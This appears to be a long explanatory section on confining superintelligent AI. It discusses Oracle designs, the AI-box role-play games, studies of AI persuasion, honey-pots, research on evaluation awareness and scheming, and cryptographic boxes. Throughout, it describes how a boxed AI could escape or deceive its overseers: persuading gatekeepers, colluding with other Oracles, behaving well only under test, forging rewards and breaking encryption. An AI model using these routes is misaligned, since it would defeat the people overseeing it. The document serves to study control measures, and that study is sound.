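Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When they erased a prediction, the company earned a fixed profit. When they published it, the company earned 70% of that profit plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 if the network predicted 6. The network learned only from the erased predictions. Its error fell to zero on those but not on the published ones, because publication changed the profits.

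Under their formula, a network rewarded for accurate published predictions could get a perfect score by raising the same company's profit by 75%. A published prediction of 10.5 would be exactly right, because 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. The experiment illustrates this difference in incentives on a very simple system, but it does not test whether a superintelligence would be safe.

Training could be slow and expensive, because the Oracle learns only in episodes where its answer is erased. At an erasure rate of 1%, a system that needs a thousand training episodes has to answer about 100,000 questions. Operators could erase more answers early on, but then they would have fewer to read. After each erasure, they must also find out the correct answer. If they asked whether a medical treatment works, somebody has to test the treatment, even though nobody has seen the Oracle's prediction.

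The operators also have to leave an erased question unanswered. If they ask a second Oracle the same question, the first one may anticipate this. It will then predict a world in which people have read the second Oracle's answer, and that answer may influence the result.

The design places no limit on the length of an answer, and one erasure can cover many questions. Its safety instead depends on several assumptions about motive and reward:

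- The Oracle cares only about the reward for the current episode.
- It cannot manipulate the automatic scoring system or obtain a reward after being shut down.
- The hidden answers really do stay hidden.

The assumption about the Oracle's goals is especially demanding for a system that learns its goals through training. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* describes teaching safe behaviour by reinforcement learning, which trains a system with rewards, as much easier than writing down the right goals. This approach is also much harder to check, because people cannot readily tell what goals the trained system has. If a counterfactual Oracle learned some other goal that depended on its readers, it could use answers of any length to influence them, and the mathematical result, though still correct, would not apply to it.

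### The low-bandwidth Oracle

The second design in Armstrong and O'Rourke's paper lets people read every answer but restricts the Oracle to a list of permitted ones. The designers must ensure that no answer on the list could lead to the Oracle's release. One approach is to estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only answers shorter than that. In the most extreme version, the Oracle answers a single yes/no question.

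The Oracle earns a reward for choosing the right answer from the list. If it has to choose the company whose shares will perform best over the next week, for example, it might get a reward of 1 for choosing the best performer, 0 for the worst, and something in between for the others. This gives it a reason to answer well, which the limit on bits alone does not. The operators can also reward it according to their own later judgement. To decide which research project to fund, they could fund both the one it recommends and another chosen at random, then reward it if its choice does better.

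People who read the Oracle's answer may make it come true. For example, investors who hear that the Oracle has chosen a company may buy its shares and push up the price. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not the Oracle replies, a property they call "top answer preserving". The worst questions let the Oracle make an unlikely outcome likely by naming it.

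The reward must again cover only one answer. An Oracle that cares about later rewards might give a series of answers that are harmless separately but dangerous together, and several Oracles could do the same. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine designers who consider any five-bit message safe but want to ask a question with 1,024 possible answers, which needs ten bits. They ask one Oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. If the designers cannot check the first half before they receive the second, each Oracle can supply half of a dangerous message, and both gain if it leads to their release. Even if all 32 five-bit messages are safe individually, some of the 1,024 possible pairs may be dangerous.

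The solution is to break the question into parts that people can verify separately, and to reward and shut down each Oracle before starting the next. This limits the design to questions that people can divide this way.

No Oracle can add an answer to the list, however intelligent it is. Whether the listed answers are safe is a judgement about people and the world, and Armstrong and O'Rourke say only that they expect a bare "yes" or "no" to be very unlikely to secure an Oracle's release. Their model also treats escape as the danger to avoid, so it doesn't cover a wrong answer that causes a disaster while the Oracle stays in its box, except to the extent that the reward discourages wrong answers.

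### Finding useful questions and keeping the limits

The LessWrong poster in *link ai boxing is news somehow* doubted that anyone could construct a safe question for "a non-trivial case". Yampolskiy's conditions are restrictive because experts seldom consider two options exactly equally likely, and there is little reason to ask a superintelligence a question that people could easily answer themselves.

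The objection goes too far, though, because a few bits can save a great deal of work. Suppose scientists have 1,024 candidate drugs, exactly one of which works, and each takes three years to test. Testing them one at a time would take about 1,500 years on average. Ten yes/no questions would identify the right one, since each answer can rule out half of the remaining candidates. The scientists could then test that drug in three years and find out whether the answers were correct.

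This example stretches Yampolskiy's definition, because people would need many centuries to answer the questions unaided. It also has the same weakness as the two cancer treatments, since a drug that passes its trials may still do harm that the trials didn't detect. Above all, the scientists must already have the right drug on their list. An AI that can only choose among human ideas cannot contribute new ones, which are what many people would want from a superintelligence.

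The poster also worried that a determined superintelligence could make people want to relax the constraints "bit by bit". It might not need to argue for this, since a long run of correct answers could lead people to ask for probabilities instead of "yes" or "no", and then for explanations. Moving from yes/no answers to three-decimal probabilities raises the total information in twenty answers from 20 bits to 199, yet each change may seem reasonable to the experts who approve it.

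Operators would be under pressure to loosen the restrictions even if the AI were honest. Babcock's slides for *The AGI Containment Problem* describe a small number of multiple-choice questions as the strictest possible policy, and list it among the expensive strategies. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* warns that an Oracle could become so important to the economy that people would not dare turn it off. Designers could build the restriction into the hardware, for instance by giving the machine a lamp as its only output. Operators would then have to rebuild the machine to get longer answers, which would give them time to reconsider but would not stop them.

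## Human gatekeepers and the AI-box experiments

Limits on questions and answers last only as long as the people in charge follow them. Somebody has to read what a confined AI writes, and that person may also be able to release it or loosen its restrictions. Writers on confinement call this person the gatekeeper. *The AGI Containment Problem* warns that an AGI may have reason to convince its developers and operators to do dangerous things.

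### The first two games

The best-known evidence about gatekeepers comes from a role-playing game. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of superintelligence, had often heard people suggest keeping an AI in sealed hardware and talking to it through a single text channel. He thought a superintelligence would persuade its gatekeepers to let it out. When people told him that nothing an AI said could make them release it, he offered to play the AI. They would talk in a private chat channel for at least two hours, and he would pay them if he was still in the box at the end.

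Yudkowsky played Nathan Russell for $10 in March 2002 and David McFadzean for $20 that July. Both let him out. Before his game, McFadzean knew the result of the first one and still couldn't imagine anything that would change his mind.

For these two games the players had agreed only on secrecy and the two-hour minimum. Yudkowsky wrote fuller rules afterwards, though he says he had already kept to the AI player's part of them:

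- The AI player may not offer the other player money or anything else real. Inside the game, the AI can promise the gatekeeper whatever it likes.
- The gatekeeper must release the AI knowingly and voluntarily. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words does not count, and neither does getting the gatekeeper to accept a blueprint that a real AI could use to escape.
- The gatekeeper must keep talking until the time is up, but may resist by any means, including bad logic and flat refusal.
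- There is one gatekeeper, who has both the power and the right to release the AI and may not consult friends.
- The AI player decides how any test turns out. A gatekeeper who demands a cure for cancer receives one, and cannot announce that it killed the patients.
- Neither player ever reveals anything except the result, unless both agree.

The ban on tricks makes the game harder for the AI player than a real escape would be, because a real AI could escape through a gatekeeper's carelessness as well as by persuasion. The rules about tests and friends make the game easier for the AI player, because a real laboratory could try the cure on mice and its staff could talk to one another before deciding.

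Yudkowsky imposed secrecy so that nobody could read the winning argument and say it would not have worked on them. His one hint since then, in the essay *Shut up and do the impossible!*, is that he used no clever trick and "just did it the hard way".

### Later games

The same essay describes three more games. People had begun offering Yudkowsky thousands of dollars if he could talk his way out, and he accepted after checking that they could afford to lose the money. He won the first and lost the next two, then stopped because he did not like the person he turned into when he started to lose.

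Yudkowsky won both games played for small stakes and one of the three played for large stakes. The larger stakes may have helped people hold out, but the later opponents also differed in other ways. Yudkowsky thought they were curious rather than sincerely convinced that even a superintelligence could not persuade them. Five games are too few to separate the effect of the money from the effect of the person.

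According to LessWrong's reference page *AI Boxing*, Justin Corwin played 26 games, many more than Yudkowsky. His games had no time limit, and he approached his opponents himself, whereas Yudkowsky's had come to him. The page also reports that both men got out in many games but not all.

In 2013, *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* reported one win for Tuxedage as the gatekeeper and one as the AI. SoundLogic, the gatekeeper who lost, had won every previous game in that role. Tuxedage thought this was the first recorded win for an AI player other than Yudkowsky, overlooking Corwin's games. Another copy of the post with its discussion, *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again and won*, mentions a fee of $20 for playing this game and a further $40 for winning it.

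Tuxedage then changed the rules to require the gatekeeper to pay attention. Yudkowsky's version seemed to let a gatekeeper type "k" after every message without reading it. The change is fairer to the AI player, but it means results from the two versions cannot simply be added together.

Both AI players and gatekeepers have won further games. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* is one gatekeeper's account of losing. LessWrong also lists a published log of a game between the users MileyCyrus and Dorikka, so not every game has stayed secret.

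### What a game can show

In his 2012 paper, Yampolskiy dismissed Yudkowsky's games as "unscientific and explicitly designed to show impossibility of confinement". The charge that they were unscientific is hard to dispute. The games had no control group, no random choice of gatekeepers and no record that an outsider could check. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

Yudkowsky answers the second half by saying that the players were trying to settle a particular dispute. One side claimed that nothing anyone could say would make them open the box. A single release refutes that claim for the person who made it, just as a single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, even if the person who found it wanted to find one. Yudkowsky also concludes more generally that people who cannot think of an argument that would convince them have learned only that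 their own search has failed so far.

The AI-box experiments support only a narrow reply to Yampolskiy, that a designer should not rely on a gatekeeper's confidence. Some people who were sure they could not be persuaded gave in to a human persuader within an evening. This does not show that confinement is impossible, or even that most gatekeepers would fail. Yampolskiy himself took the danger of persuasion seriously, as his safe questions show.

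The games cannot be used to estimate how often gatekeepers would release the AI. Yudkowsky's five opponents were volunteers from a small community that already talked a great deal about superintelligence, not a random sample of gatekeepers. Even with a random sample, three releases in five games would be consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 15% and 95% (the 95% confidence interval). Counting published games would not give the rate either, because people are more likely to write up a surprising result.

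Keeping the transcripts secret weakens even the existence proof, because an AI player might have won with an argument that works only in a game. For example, the player might have argued that a release would teach the public to take the danger seriously, a reason that no real gatekeeper would have. Publishing the transcripts would settle the matter. A trusted third party could also read them and report whether the argument would carry over to a real box, without revealing it. To address a different doubt, Hal Finney, a reader of Yudkowsky's page, suggested that outsiders question the gatekeeper in public before the game, so that everyone could see how firm the gatekeeper's commitment was.

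It is also unclear whether a role-player is easier to persuade than a real gatekeeper. In the LessWrong discussion *AI Box Role Plays*, one commenter argues that a real gatekeeper should be harder to persuade, because the fate of the world matters more than a game. Another replies that a real gatekeeper can be persuaded if opening the box would have better consequences, whereas a player who wants to win will ignore imaginary consequences. Both effects are plausible, because high stakes make people careful but also make a genuine offer harder to refuse. The parent of a dying child would listen to an AI that had already produced several working medicines, a temptation that someone playing for $20 does not face.

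### Measured persuasion

Unlike the AI-box games, controlled experiments can measure how well AI systems persuade people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four preregistered experiments at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded.

In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, then rated it again after a text conversation with a persuader. The persuader was either an AI or a human, and participants were not told which. A typical conversation had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The table shows the average shift towards the persuader's side, compared with the control group.

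| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | About 13 earlier conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | A further 8 hours with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
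| AI systems | 6 models | Instructions to supply information | about 13 |

The debaters included four world champions, and they had chosen the issues. The best human persuaders could win up to £1,000. The AI systems still led them by 4.6 points, and by 4.1 points after the coaching. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI came to support it, compared with 24% to 34% of those in the various human groups.

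The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it gives. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human speed and length, the number of checkable claims in its conversations fell from about 37 to 12, and it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted the size of the shift well, whether or not the claims were true. Participants could barely tell when a persuader was making false claims.

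The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

The effects had faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversations about policy. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on a new decision about donating. This is only partly reassuring for a gatekeeper, who can release the AI in a moment and may regret it too late.

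Unlike a trained gatekeeper, these participants had no instructions to resist, lost nothing by changing their minds about a policy, and did not know that they might be talking to an adversary. An average shift in opinion is also weak evidence about whether someone would abandon a firm refusal. Someone who moves from 2 to 15 on a scale of willingness to release an AI is still a long way from releasing it. The coaching taught debaters to persuade, so it does not show how much training would help people resist persuasion.

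The experiments probably understate how persuasive a superintelligence would be. They tested commercial models from 2025 and early 2026, which mostly had a quarter of an hour with each stranger and followed one simple strategy, whereas operators might talk to a confined AI for months. The results confirm part of Yudkowsky's assumption, because systems well short of superintelligence already persuade better in text than the human experts in the study. The experiments do not measure how often a prepared person would open a box.

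### Procedures for the staff

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom proposed rules for people working with an Oracle. Staff would avoid long, undirected conversations with it and prepare their questions in advance, perhaps by publishing them or putting them to a vote. Several people would interpret the answers independently, and as much of the procedure as possible would be automated.

The ban on long conversations assumes that persuasion takes time. This is plausible for human persuaders, since Yudkowsky advised anyone playing the AI to ask for at least two hours. It also fits the finding that an AI loses its lead when it has to write briefly and slowly, though the slowed AI still moved opinions by nearly ten points in about six exchanges. A time limit can restrict how much an AI writes, but the effect on a reader still depends on the AI's skill.

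Independent readers can help if the AI can persuade each of them only some of the time. Suppose there are three readers, and the AI has an independent 30% chance of persuading each one to release it. If all three must agree, its chance of release falls to 2.7%. If a majority is enough, the chance is about 22%. But if any one reader can release it alone, the chance rises to 66%, higher than with a single reader. The protection shrinks as the AI becomes more persuasive. With a 99% chance per reader, it would persuade all three 97% of the time.

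Making the gatekeepers independent of one another is also difficult. Three engineers with the same training and the same hopes for the project may fall for the same argument, and if they discuss the answers, the first to be convinced can try to persuade the others. Yudkowsky suggested that others test such arrangements in future games. In one variant, the AI must convince every member of a committee, or most of them. In another, each member is able to release the AI alone but is allowed to do so only together with the rest, and the AI can talk to any of them in secret.

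Publishing the questions or voting on them stops an AI from steering a conversation one step at a time, because its reply cannot prompt an unplanned question from the person at the keyboard. It also lets outsiders object to a question that would give the AI too much freedom. However, earlier answers can influence the next list of questions, and over a year of useful answers an Oracle could shape what the voters want to know. The rule therefore assumes that the AI cannot persuade the public, or a committee, through answers it knows they will read. False claims moved the Oxford participants, who were members of the public, about as much as true ones.

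### Unintelligent supervisors

The strictest of these proposals is Yampolskiy's rule that people interact with the AI only through unintelligent programs that cannot release it. The AI cannot sway these programs with flattery, threats or appeals to pity, and a person it has convinced has no way to release it on impulse.

However, a person still reads the answers and can act on them outside the building. If an answer persuades a scientist to build a machine, it doesn't matter that a simple program delivered it. People also installed the supervising program and can replace it. Without a release option, letting the AI out requires engineering work rather than a moment's decision, which gives colleagues time to notice. This helps against an AI that can win over one tired operator, but much less against one that can convince management.

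An AI that cannot argue with a program can still look for an input that makes the program misbehave, so the defence depends partly on how good the AI is at finding flaws. Engineers can check a one-bit filter completely, but longer answers are harder to filter. A simple program can block the words "let me out", but it cannot recognise a sincere-sounding paragraph that makes the reader feel guilty about the AI's captivity. A program that could judge how such a paragraph would affect a person would need a good understanding of people and language, so it would no longer be unintelligent.

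Babcock and colleagues wanted container software to guard against social engineering as well as leaks and attacks on computers. Software can do this by limiting how much an AI writes, to whom and when. Within those limits the AI still chooses its words, so the protection ultimately depends on the judgement of whoever reads them.

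## Measures that depend on what the AI does not know

An AI can more easily manipulate its gatekeepers if it knows a lot about people, and get round a safeguard if it knows how the safeguard works. Several proposals therefore try to hide something from it, such as the real world, the timing of tests, the answers of other AIs, or the key to an encrypted program. Some of these secrets are much safer than others. A superintelligence might work out from small oddities in its surroundings that it lives in a simulation, but it cannot work out by reasoning alone how a coin landed in another room.

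### Virtual worlds

Chalmers wanted to create the AI in a simulated world, and Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom considered doing the same with an Oracle. Such a world imitates everything the AI can perceive, not just a computer as a virtual machine does. Ideally, the AI's goals also concern only things inside the simulated world.

Suppose engineers want a lighter footbridge. They simulate a river, a supply of steel and the laws of mechanics, and give the AI the goal of getting loads across the river. When it produces a good design, they copy it. The AI has no reason to deceive the engineers, because it doesn't know they exist.

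Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom thought this could work for narrow technical questions like the footbridge, but considered it self-defeating once the AI has to know about people. To give useful advice on a country's pensions, an AI needs a world whose inhabitants save, vote and worry about old age much as real people do. It would learn from them the human psychology it would need to manipulate its operators. It could also learn that people build computers and run simulations on them.

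Even a world without people may contain clues that it is simulated. Most computers store fractions in binary and round them off, so adding 0.1 and 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004. An AI that found rounding errors like this in its world's physics could guess that a computer was calculating that physics. The designers can hide some of these errors by calculating more precisely, but they have to anticipate what the AI will measure.

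Nested virtual worlds are meant to protect against an AI that discovers it is in a simulation. If it breaks out of one world, it arrives in another, where the operators can see that it tried to escape and can shut it down. An AI that suspects this arrangement can never be sure that it has reached the real world, so it may decide that escaping is too risky.

The deterrent works only if the outer world looks real to an AI that has just recognized the inner one as a simulation. A convincing outer world needs computers, operators and a society that built them, so the designers again have to simulate people. If they use the same software for both worlds, the flaw that let the AI out of the inner world may also let it out of the outer one. Nesting therefore delays an escape and gives the designers a chance to detect it, but it still assumes that the AI is bad at telling simulations from reality.

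### Honey-pots

In computer security, a honey-pot is a trap that looks like a valuable or poorly defended target. For a confined AI, it might be an apparently unguarded internet connection that leads nowhere and alerts the operators when the AI uses it. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom called honey-pots nearly useless against a superintelligence, because it would probably recognise the trap.

Operators learn a great deal if an AI takes the bait, but they may learn very little if it doesn't. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that their AI is hostile, and that a harmless AI would never touch the connection. If a hostile AI takes the bait 90% of the time, an AI that passes has only a 9% chance of being hostile. But if a hostile superintelligence recognises the trap 99% of the time, the chance after a pass is still 49.7%, even though the operators may be more confident than before.

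Honey-pots could still deter an AI that knows they exist but can't identify them. It might ignore a real hole in its container because the hole could be a trap. This works only while real and fake holes look alike, but the AI can take as long as it likes to compare them.

According to the slides for *The AGI Containment Problem*, AGIs with many different goals would want to score well on tests. A hostile AGI that knows it is being tested therefore has a reason to behave well until the test is over.

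### Models that recognise tests

Experiments in 2025 showed that existing language models could recognise many tests, an ability that researchers call evaluation awareness. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, which means that if it were given one random test and one random real case, it would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human comparison group scored 0.92.

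In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking an instruction or hiding relevant information. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. The trained model also mentioned more often in its written reasoning that it might be in an alignment test. The researchers found evidence that this awareness itself reduced covert behaviour, so some of the improvement may disappear in real use.

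Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a safety report from the same month, reports that the model remarked on being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit. This count can miss cases, because a model may recognise a test without saying so. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal activity associated with recognising tests, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

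These studies support the pessimism of Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, because models far less intelligent than a superintelligence could recognise ordinary tests. However, none of the studies used a honey-pot that a security team had spent months disguising.

Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, proposes looking for the moment when an AI first decides to work against its owners. An AI cannot start hiding its thoughts before it decides to hide them, so the decision might be visible. Turchin warns that it could be visible for as little as a millisecond, depending on the design of the AI and its controls. The method also requires an outside observer to be able to read the AI's thoughts, which most neural networks do not allow. Written reasoning gives a partial view, as in the Apollo tests, but a model that knows people read its reasoning has an incentive to leave things out.

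### Checking a sample of the answers

Operators can also check some of an Oracle's answers without telling it which ones. If they choose by rolling dice, even a superintelligence cannot predict the choice. Random checks are therefore easier to keep secret than a honey-pot, though they may still miss the answer that matters.

Suppose an Oracle gives wrong answers at a rate *p*, and its errors are independent of one another. The chance that 1,000 randomly chosen answers are all right is

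(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰.

If the operators check 1,000 answers and find no mistakes, they can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 0.3%, because at that rate the chance of finding no mistakes would be about 5%. In general, if they find no mistakes, this upper limit is about three divided by the number of checks.

That is a good result for a machine that makes random mistakes. But if the Oracle has given a million answers, an error rate just below 0.3% still allows nearly 3,000 wrong ones. If just one of the million is a lie, a sample of 1,000 has a one-in-a-thousand chance of including it. If the Oracle is saving its lie for a question that nobody has asked yet, such as how to stop a new epidemic, the sample cannot include it, and all 1,000 answers will be correct, as they would be from an Oracle that always tells the truth.

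The sample also has to include questions that are hard to check. If the operators check only arithmetic and chemistry, because the correct answers are easy to find, the Oracle can lie about politics without being caught. The operators could prevent this by checking every important answer, but that is rarely possible.

Turchin points out that limiting the number of questions lowers the required safety standard. If an AI answers 1,000 questions with a one in 10,000 chance of a catastrophic error each time, it has about a 90% chance of finishing without one. Confirming an error rate that low by random checks would take about 30,000 correct answers in a row. The calculation also assumes that a catastrophe is an accident equally likely on every question, whereas a hostile Oracle can choose when to cause one. Turchin thinks that a sufficiently intelligent Oracle would be unsafe to run even once.

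### Comparing several Oracles

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom also considered asking several Oracles, with different designs or goals, the same question. The Oracles have no contact with one another, and each does better if its answer matches the others'. To match them, an Oracle has to guess what they will answer. The truth is a natural Schelling point because all of them can work it out.

If the Oracles lie independently, comparing their answers is a powerful way to catch lies. Suppose a question has 1,000 possible answers, one of them true, and two lying Oracles each pick a false answer at random. They will agree about one time in a thousand. But a yes/no question has only one false answer, so two lying Oracles always agree. This conflicts with the restrictions in Yampolskiy's safe questions, because the shortest answers, which are the safest against hidden messages, also make lies hardest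 to catch by comparison.

The larger difficulty is that the Oracles could converge on a Schelling point other than the truth, such as the answer that the operators hope to hear or the one most likely to lead to the release of an Oracle. They could do this even if their goals differ. If the basic AI drives thesis is right, a system with the goal of proving theorems and one with the goal of making steel may both prefer to be free. A superintelligence is likely to be better than people at finding such points, and at predicting that another superintelligence will find them too.

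Oracles can also agree by mistake, because those that learned from the same books may repeat the same errors even if their programs differ. Designers can train them on different data and give them conflicting goals, so that an answer that helps one harms another. But the designers still have to know enough about the Oracles' goals to be confident that no false answer suits them all.

Disagreement between Oracles is easier to interpret than agreement, because it means at least one of them is wrong. But the operators may have to hear arguments from several persuasive machines to find out which.

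### Computing on encrypted data

The last group of measures hides information by encrypting it. With ordinary encryption, data has to be decrypted before anyone can calculate with it. As the security expert Bruce Schneier explains in *Homomorphic Encryption Breakthrough*, doubling a number encrypted with a normal cipher and then decrypting the result gives gibberish. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with the encrypted numbers directly, so that decrypting the result gives the correct answer.

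A simple version for single bits shows how this is possible. The secret key is an odd number, here 101. To encrypt a bit, the sender adds a small even number, called noise, and a random multiple of 101:

- A first bit, 1, becomes 1 + 6 + 707 = 714.
- A second bit, also 1, becomes 1 + 8 + 505 = 514.

To decrypt a number, the key's owner divides it by 101 and looks at the remainder. An odd remainder means 1 and an even one means 0. The remainders here are 7 and 9, so both bits are 1.

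Now a stranger without the key adds the encrypted numbers and gets 1,228. The owner divides this by 101 and finds a remainder of 16, which is even, so he reads 0, the correct last binary digit of 1 + 1. If the stranger multiplies the numbers instead, he gets 366,996. The remainder is now 63, which is odd, so the owner reads 1, the correct product. The stranger has done both calculations without learning either bit. Any computation of a fixed length can be broken into additions and multiplications of bits, so in principle a computer could run an entire program this way.

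However, the noise grows with each multiplication. If the stranger multiplies 366,996 by 514, the remainders 63 and 9 multiply to 567, which is larger than the key, 101. Dividing by the key then leaves 62, so the owner reads 0 instead of 1. Real schemes use far larger numbers, but enough multiplications will still ruin the result.

In 2009, the computer scientist Craig Gentry found a way round this. The computer runs the decryption procedure under encryption, using an encrypted copy of the key. This produces a new encryption of the same bit with less noise, without revealing the bit or the key. The computer can continue for as long as it needs to by repeating this step whenever the noise gets too high. A scheme that can do this for any computation is fully homomorphic.

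### Christiano's cryptographic box

The year after Gentry's result, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2010), in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, proposed using it to confine an AI. His example is an untrusted AI that might be able to design a "friendly" one, an AI that reliably acts in people's interests. He assumes that researchers have an automatic test for friendliness. The procedure has four steps:

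1. The operators encrypt the AI's program and data, then run them on a computer kept away from the secret key.
2. The AI writes its proposed design, which is also encrypted. The operators destroy the AI.
3. A simple program, the arbiter, tests the encrypted design. The operators decrypt one bit, which tells them whether it passed.
4. If it passed, they run the new AI under encryption and decrypt only the message it produces. If it failed, they decrypt nothing else.

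The box protects against physical channels such as heat, radio waves and magnetic fields, which make ordinary isolation difficult. Under encryption, the computer performs the same sequence of operations whatever the AI is thinking, and the numbers it handles look random to anyone without the key. Christiano argues that if the AI could have any effect that a computer could detect, an observer could use that effect to distinguish the encrypted AI from an encrypted harmless program, which would break the encryption. The argument covers undiscovered channels, whereas Lampson's approach required designers to find every channel first.

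One reader of the post worried that an AI could send a message through the pattern of its program's branches, the points where a program can take one of several paths. A fixed sequence of additions and multiplications avoids this, because the computer works through every branch and uses encrypted arithmetic to keep the right result. However, the computer must do all the work for the branches it discards, and the operators must decide in advance how long the program will run.

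The key is a more serious weakness. Christiano acknowledges that the equipment used for decryption could leak part of the key through radiation. He suggests that a quantum computer could probably prevent this, but it would require more complicated cryptography. The reader who worried about branches also pointed out that an operator who holds the key might decrypt a rejected answer out of curiosity, and the box would then offer no more protection than a gatekeeper does.

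Yudkowsky objected to the friendliness test because he thought it very unlikely that people would learn to verify an AI designed by a hostile superintelligence before they could build a friendly one themselves. The proofs he had in mind were meant to preserve good intentions while trusted programmers built an AI and the AI modified itself, not to establish the intentions of a finished AI from an enemy. Christiano replied that checking a proof is usually much easier than finding it, so the superintelligence could supply the proof along with the AI. He conceded that defining friendliness precisely enough for a proof to be possible might be just as hard.

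The same box could hold an AI working on any problem whose answer a simple program can check, such as finding a short formula that correctly predicts some physical data. Christiano thought people could already verify arbiters for some useful tasks. For more complicated tasks, a reader suggested running two arbiters with different code. If each had a 50% chance of containing a flaw that the AI could exploit, the AI would fool both only 25% of the time. Another reader replied that nobody could know that the flaws were independent, which is the same difficulty as with multiple Oracles.

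The AI also has to be willing to help. It can always fail the test deliberately, and one commenter thought this might be its best plan, because if the operators responded by running a similar AI with more resources, the new AI might be more likely than a friendly AI to achieve the first one's goals. Others feared that an AI could create humanlike minds inside the box and threaten to hurt them. Encryption would stop it from delivering the threat, but operators who expected one might be influenced by it anyway.

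### Encrypted modules and rewards

Yampolskiy's 2012 protocol includes a narrower use of homomorphic encryption. Operators would obfuscate the AI's source code and hardware configuration so that they still worked but were hard to understand. They would also supply important modules of the program only in encrypted form. The AI could compute with these modules, and even use them to improve itself, but could not analyse them.

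Obfuscation alone works only if the AI lacks the skill to work out what the disguised program does. People regularly manage this, and a superintelligence should be much better at it. Encryption is stronger, but if only some modules are encrypted, an AI running outside them can attack the encryption by copying the encrypted numbers and studying them for as long as it likes. In Christiano's box, the AI's own thoughts are part of the encrypted computation, and it never sees the encrypted numbers.

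The module's results also come out encrypted, so a program with the key has to decrypt them before the rest of the AI can use them. The AI can then learn about the module from its answers. For instance, if it knows that a module calculates a straight-line formula, and inputs of 0 and 1 give 5 and 8, the formula must be 3*x* + 5. Real modules are much more complicated, but an AI could try many more inputs. It also doesn't have to understand a module to write a replacement that does the same job. The unencrypted parts of the AI could still send signals through heat or radio.

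Cryptography can protect reward signals in a similar way. An AI that learns from rewards might find it easier to forge them than to earn them. To prevent this, operators can attach a digital signature to each reward, a number that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The training program ignores any reward without a valid signature. Each signature also has to specify which answer it rewards, or the AI could keep using an old signature.

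Operators can also encrypt the rewards so that only the training program can read them, though the AI may still infer what they were from how training changes it. With or without encryption, the AI can bypass the cryptography, which only protects rewards on their way to the training program. It could alter the program that checks the signatures, or give a false answer that persuades a person to sign a reward it didn't deserve.

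### Computing power and unproved assumptions

An attacker can try to break a cipher by guessing the key, which is limited by computing power, or by finding a mathematical shortcut. A scheme has "128-bit security" if the best known attack takes about 2¹²⁸ (3.4 × 10³⁸) steps. At a billion trillion steps a second, that would take about 11 billion years. A larger computer would speed up this attack, but greater intelligence would not.

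A shortcut could let an attacker succeed in far fewer steps. In the example with 101, suppose the sender left out the noise and encrypted two 0s as 707 and 505. An attacker could find the largest number that divides both, 101, using Euclid's method, which is fast even for numbers with thousands of digits. Euclid's method doesn't work once noise is added. Cryptographers know of no efficient method that does when the numbers are large enough, but nobody has proved that none exists.

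Gentry's scheme has the same kind of gap. It relies on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The claim that this problem has no efficient solution is called a hardness assumption, and it rests mainly on people's failure to find one. Because the claim is mathematical, it limits a superintelligence as much as anyone else if it is true. But if an efficient solution exists, a superintelligence that is better at mathematics than people may find it. Christiano accepted that the box would work only if his computational assumptions were correct.

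An AI has already helped to weaken a related scheme. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a new attack on HAWK, a lattice-based digital signature scheme. Leiden University (2026), where one of HAWK's designers is a professor, describes it as an experimental system meant to resist future quantum computers. Earlier researchers had shown that a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice would permit an attack if someone could find it efficiently, but not whether anyone could. The model found such a symmetry with occasional human guidance.

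The attack is still exponential, which means that the number of steps it needs multiplies as the keys get longer, but HAWK's keys would have to be twice as long to restore the original security. According to The Hacker News (2026), the HAWK team confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme from a standards competition run by NIST, the United States standards institute. If such an attack halved the exponent of a scheme that took 2¹²⁸ steps to break, it would need only 2⁶⁴ steps, and the computer that needed 11 billion years would finish in about a fiftieth of a second.

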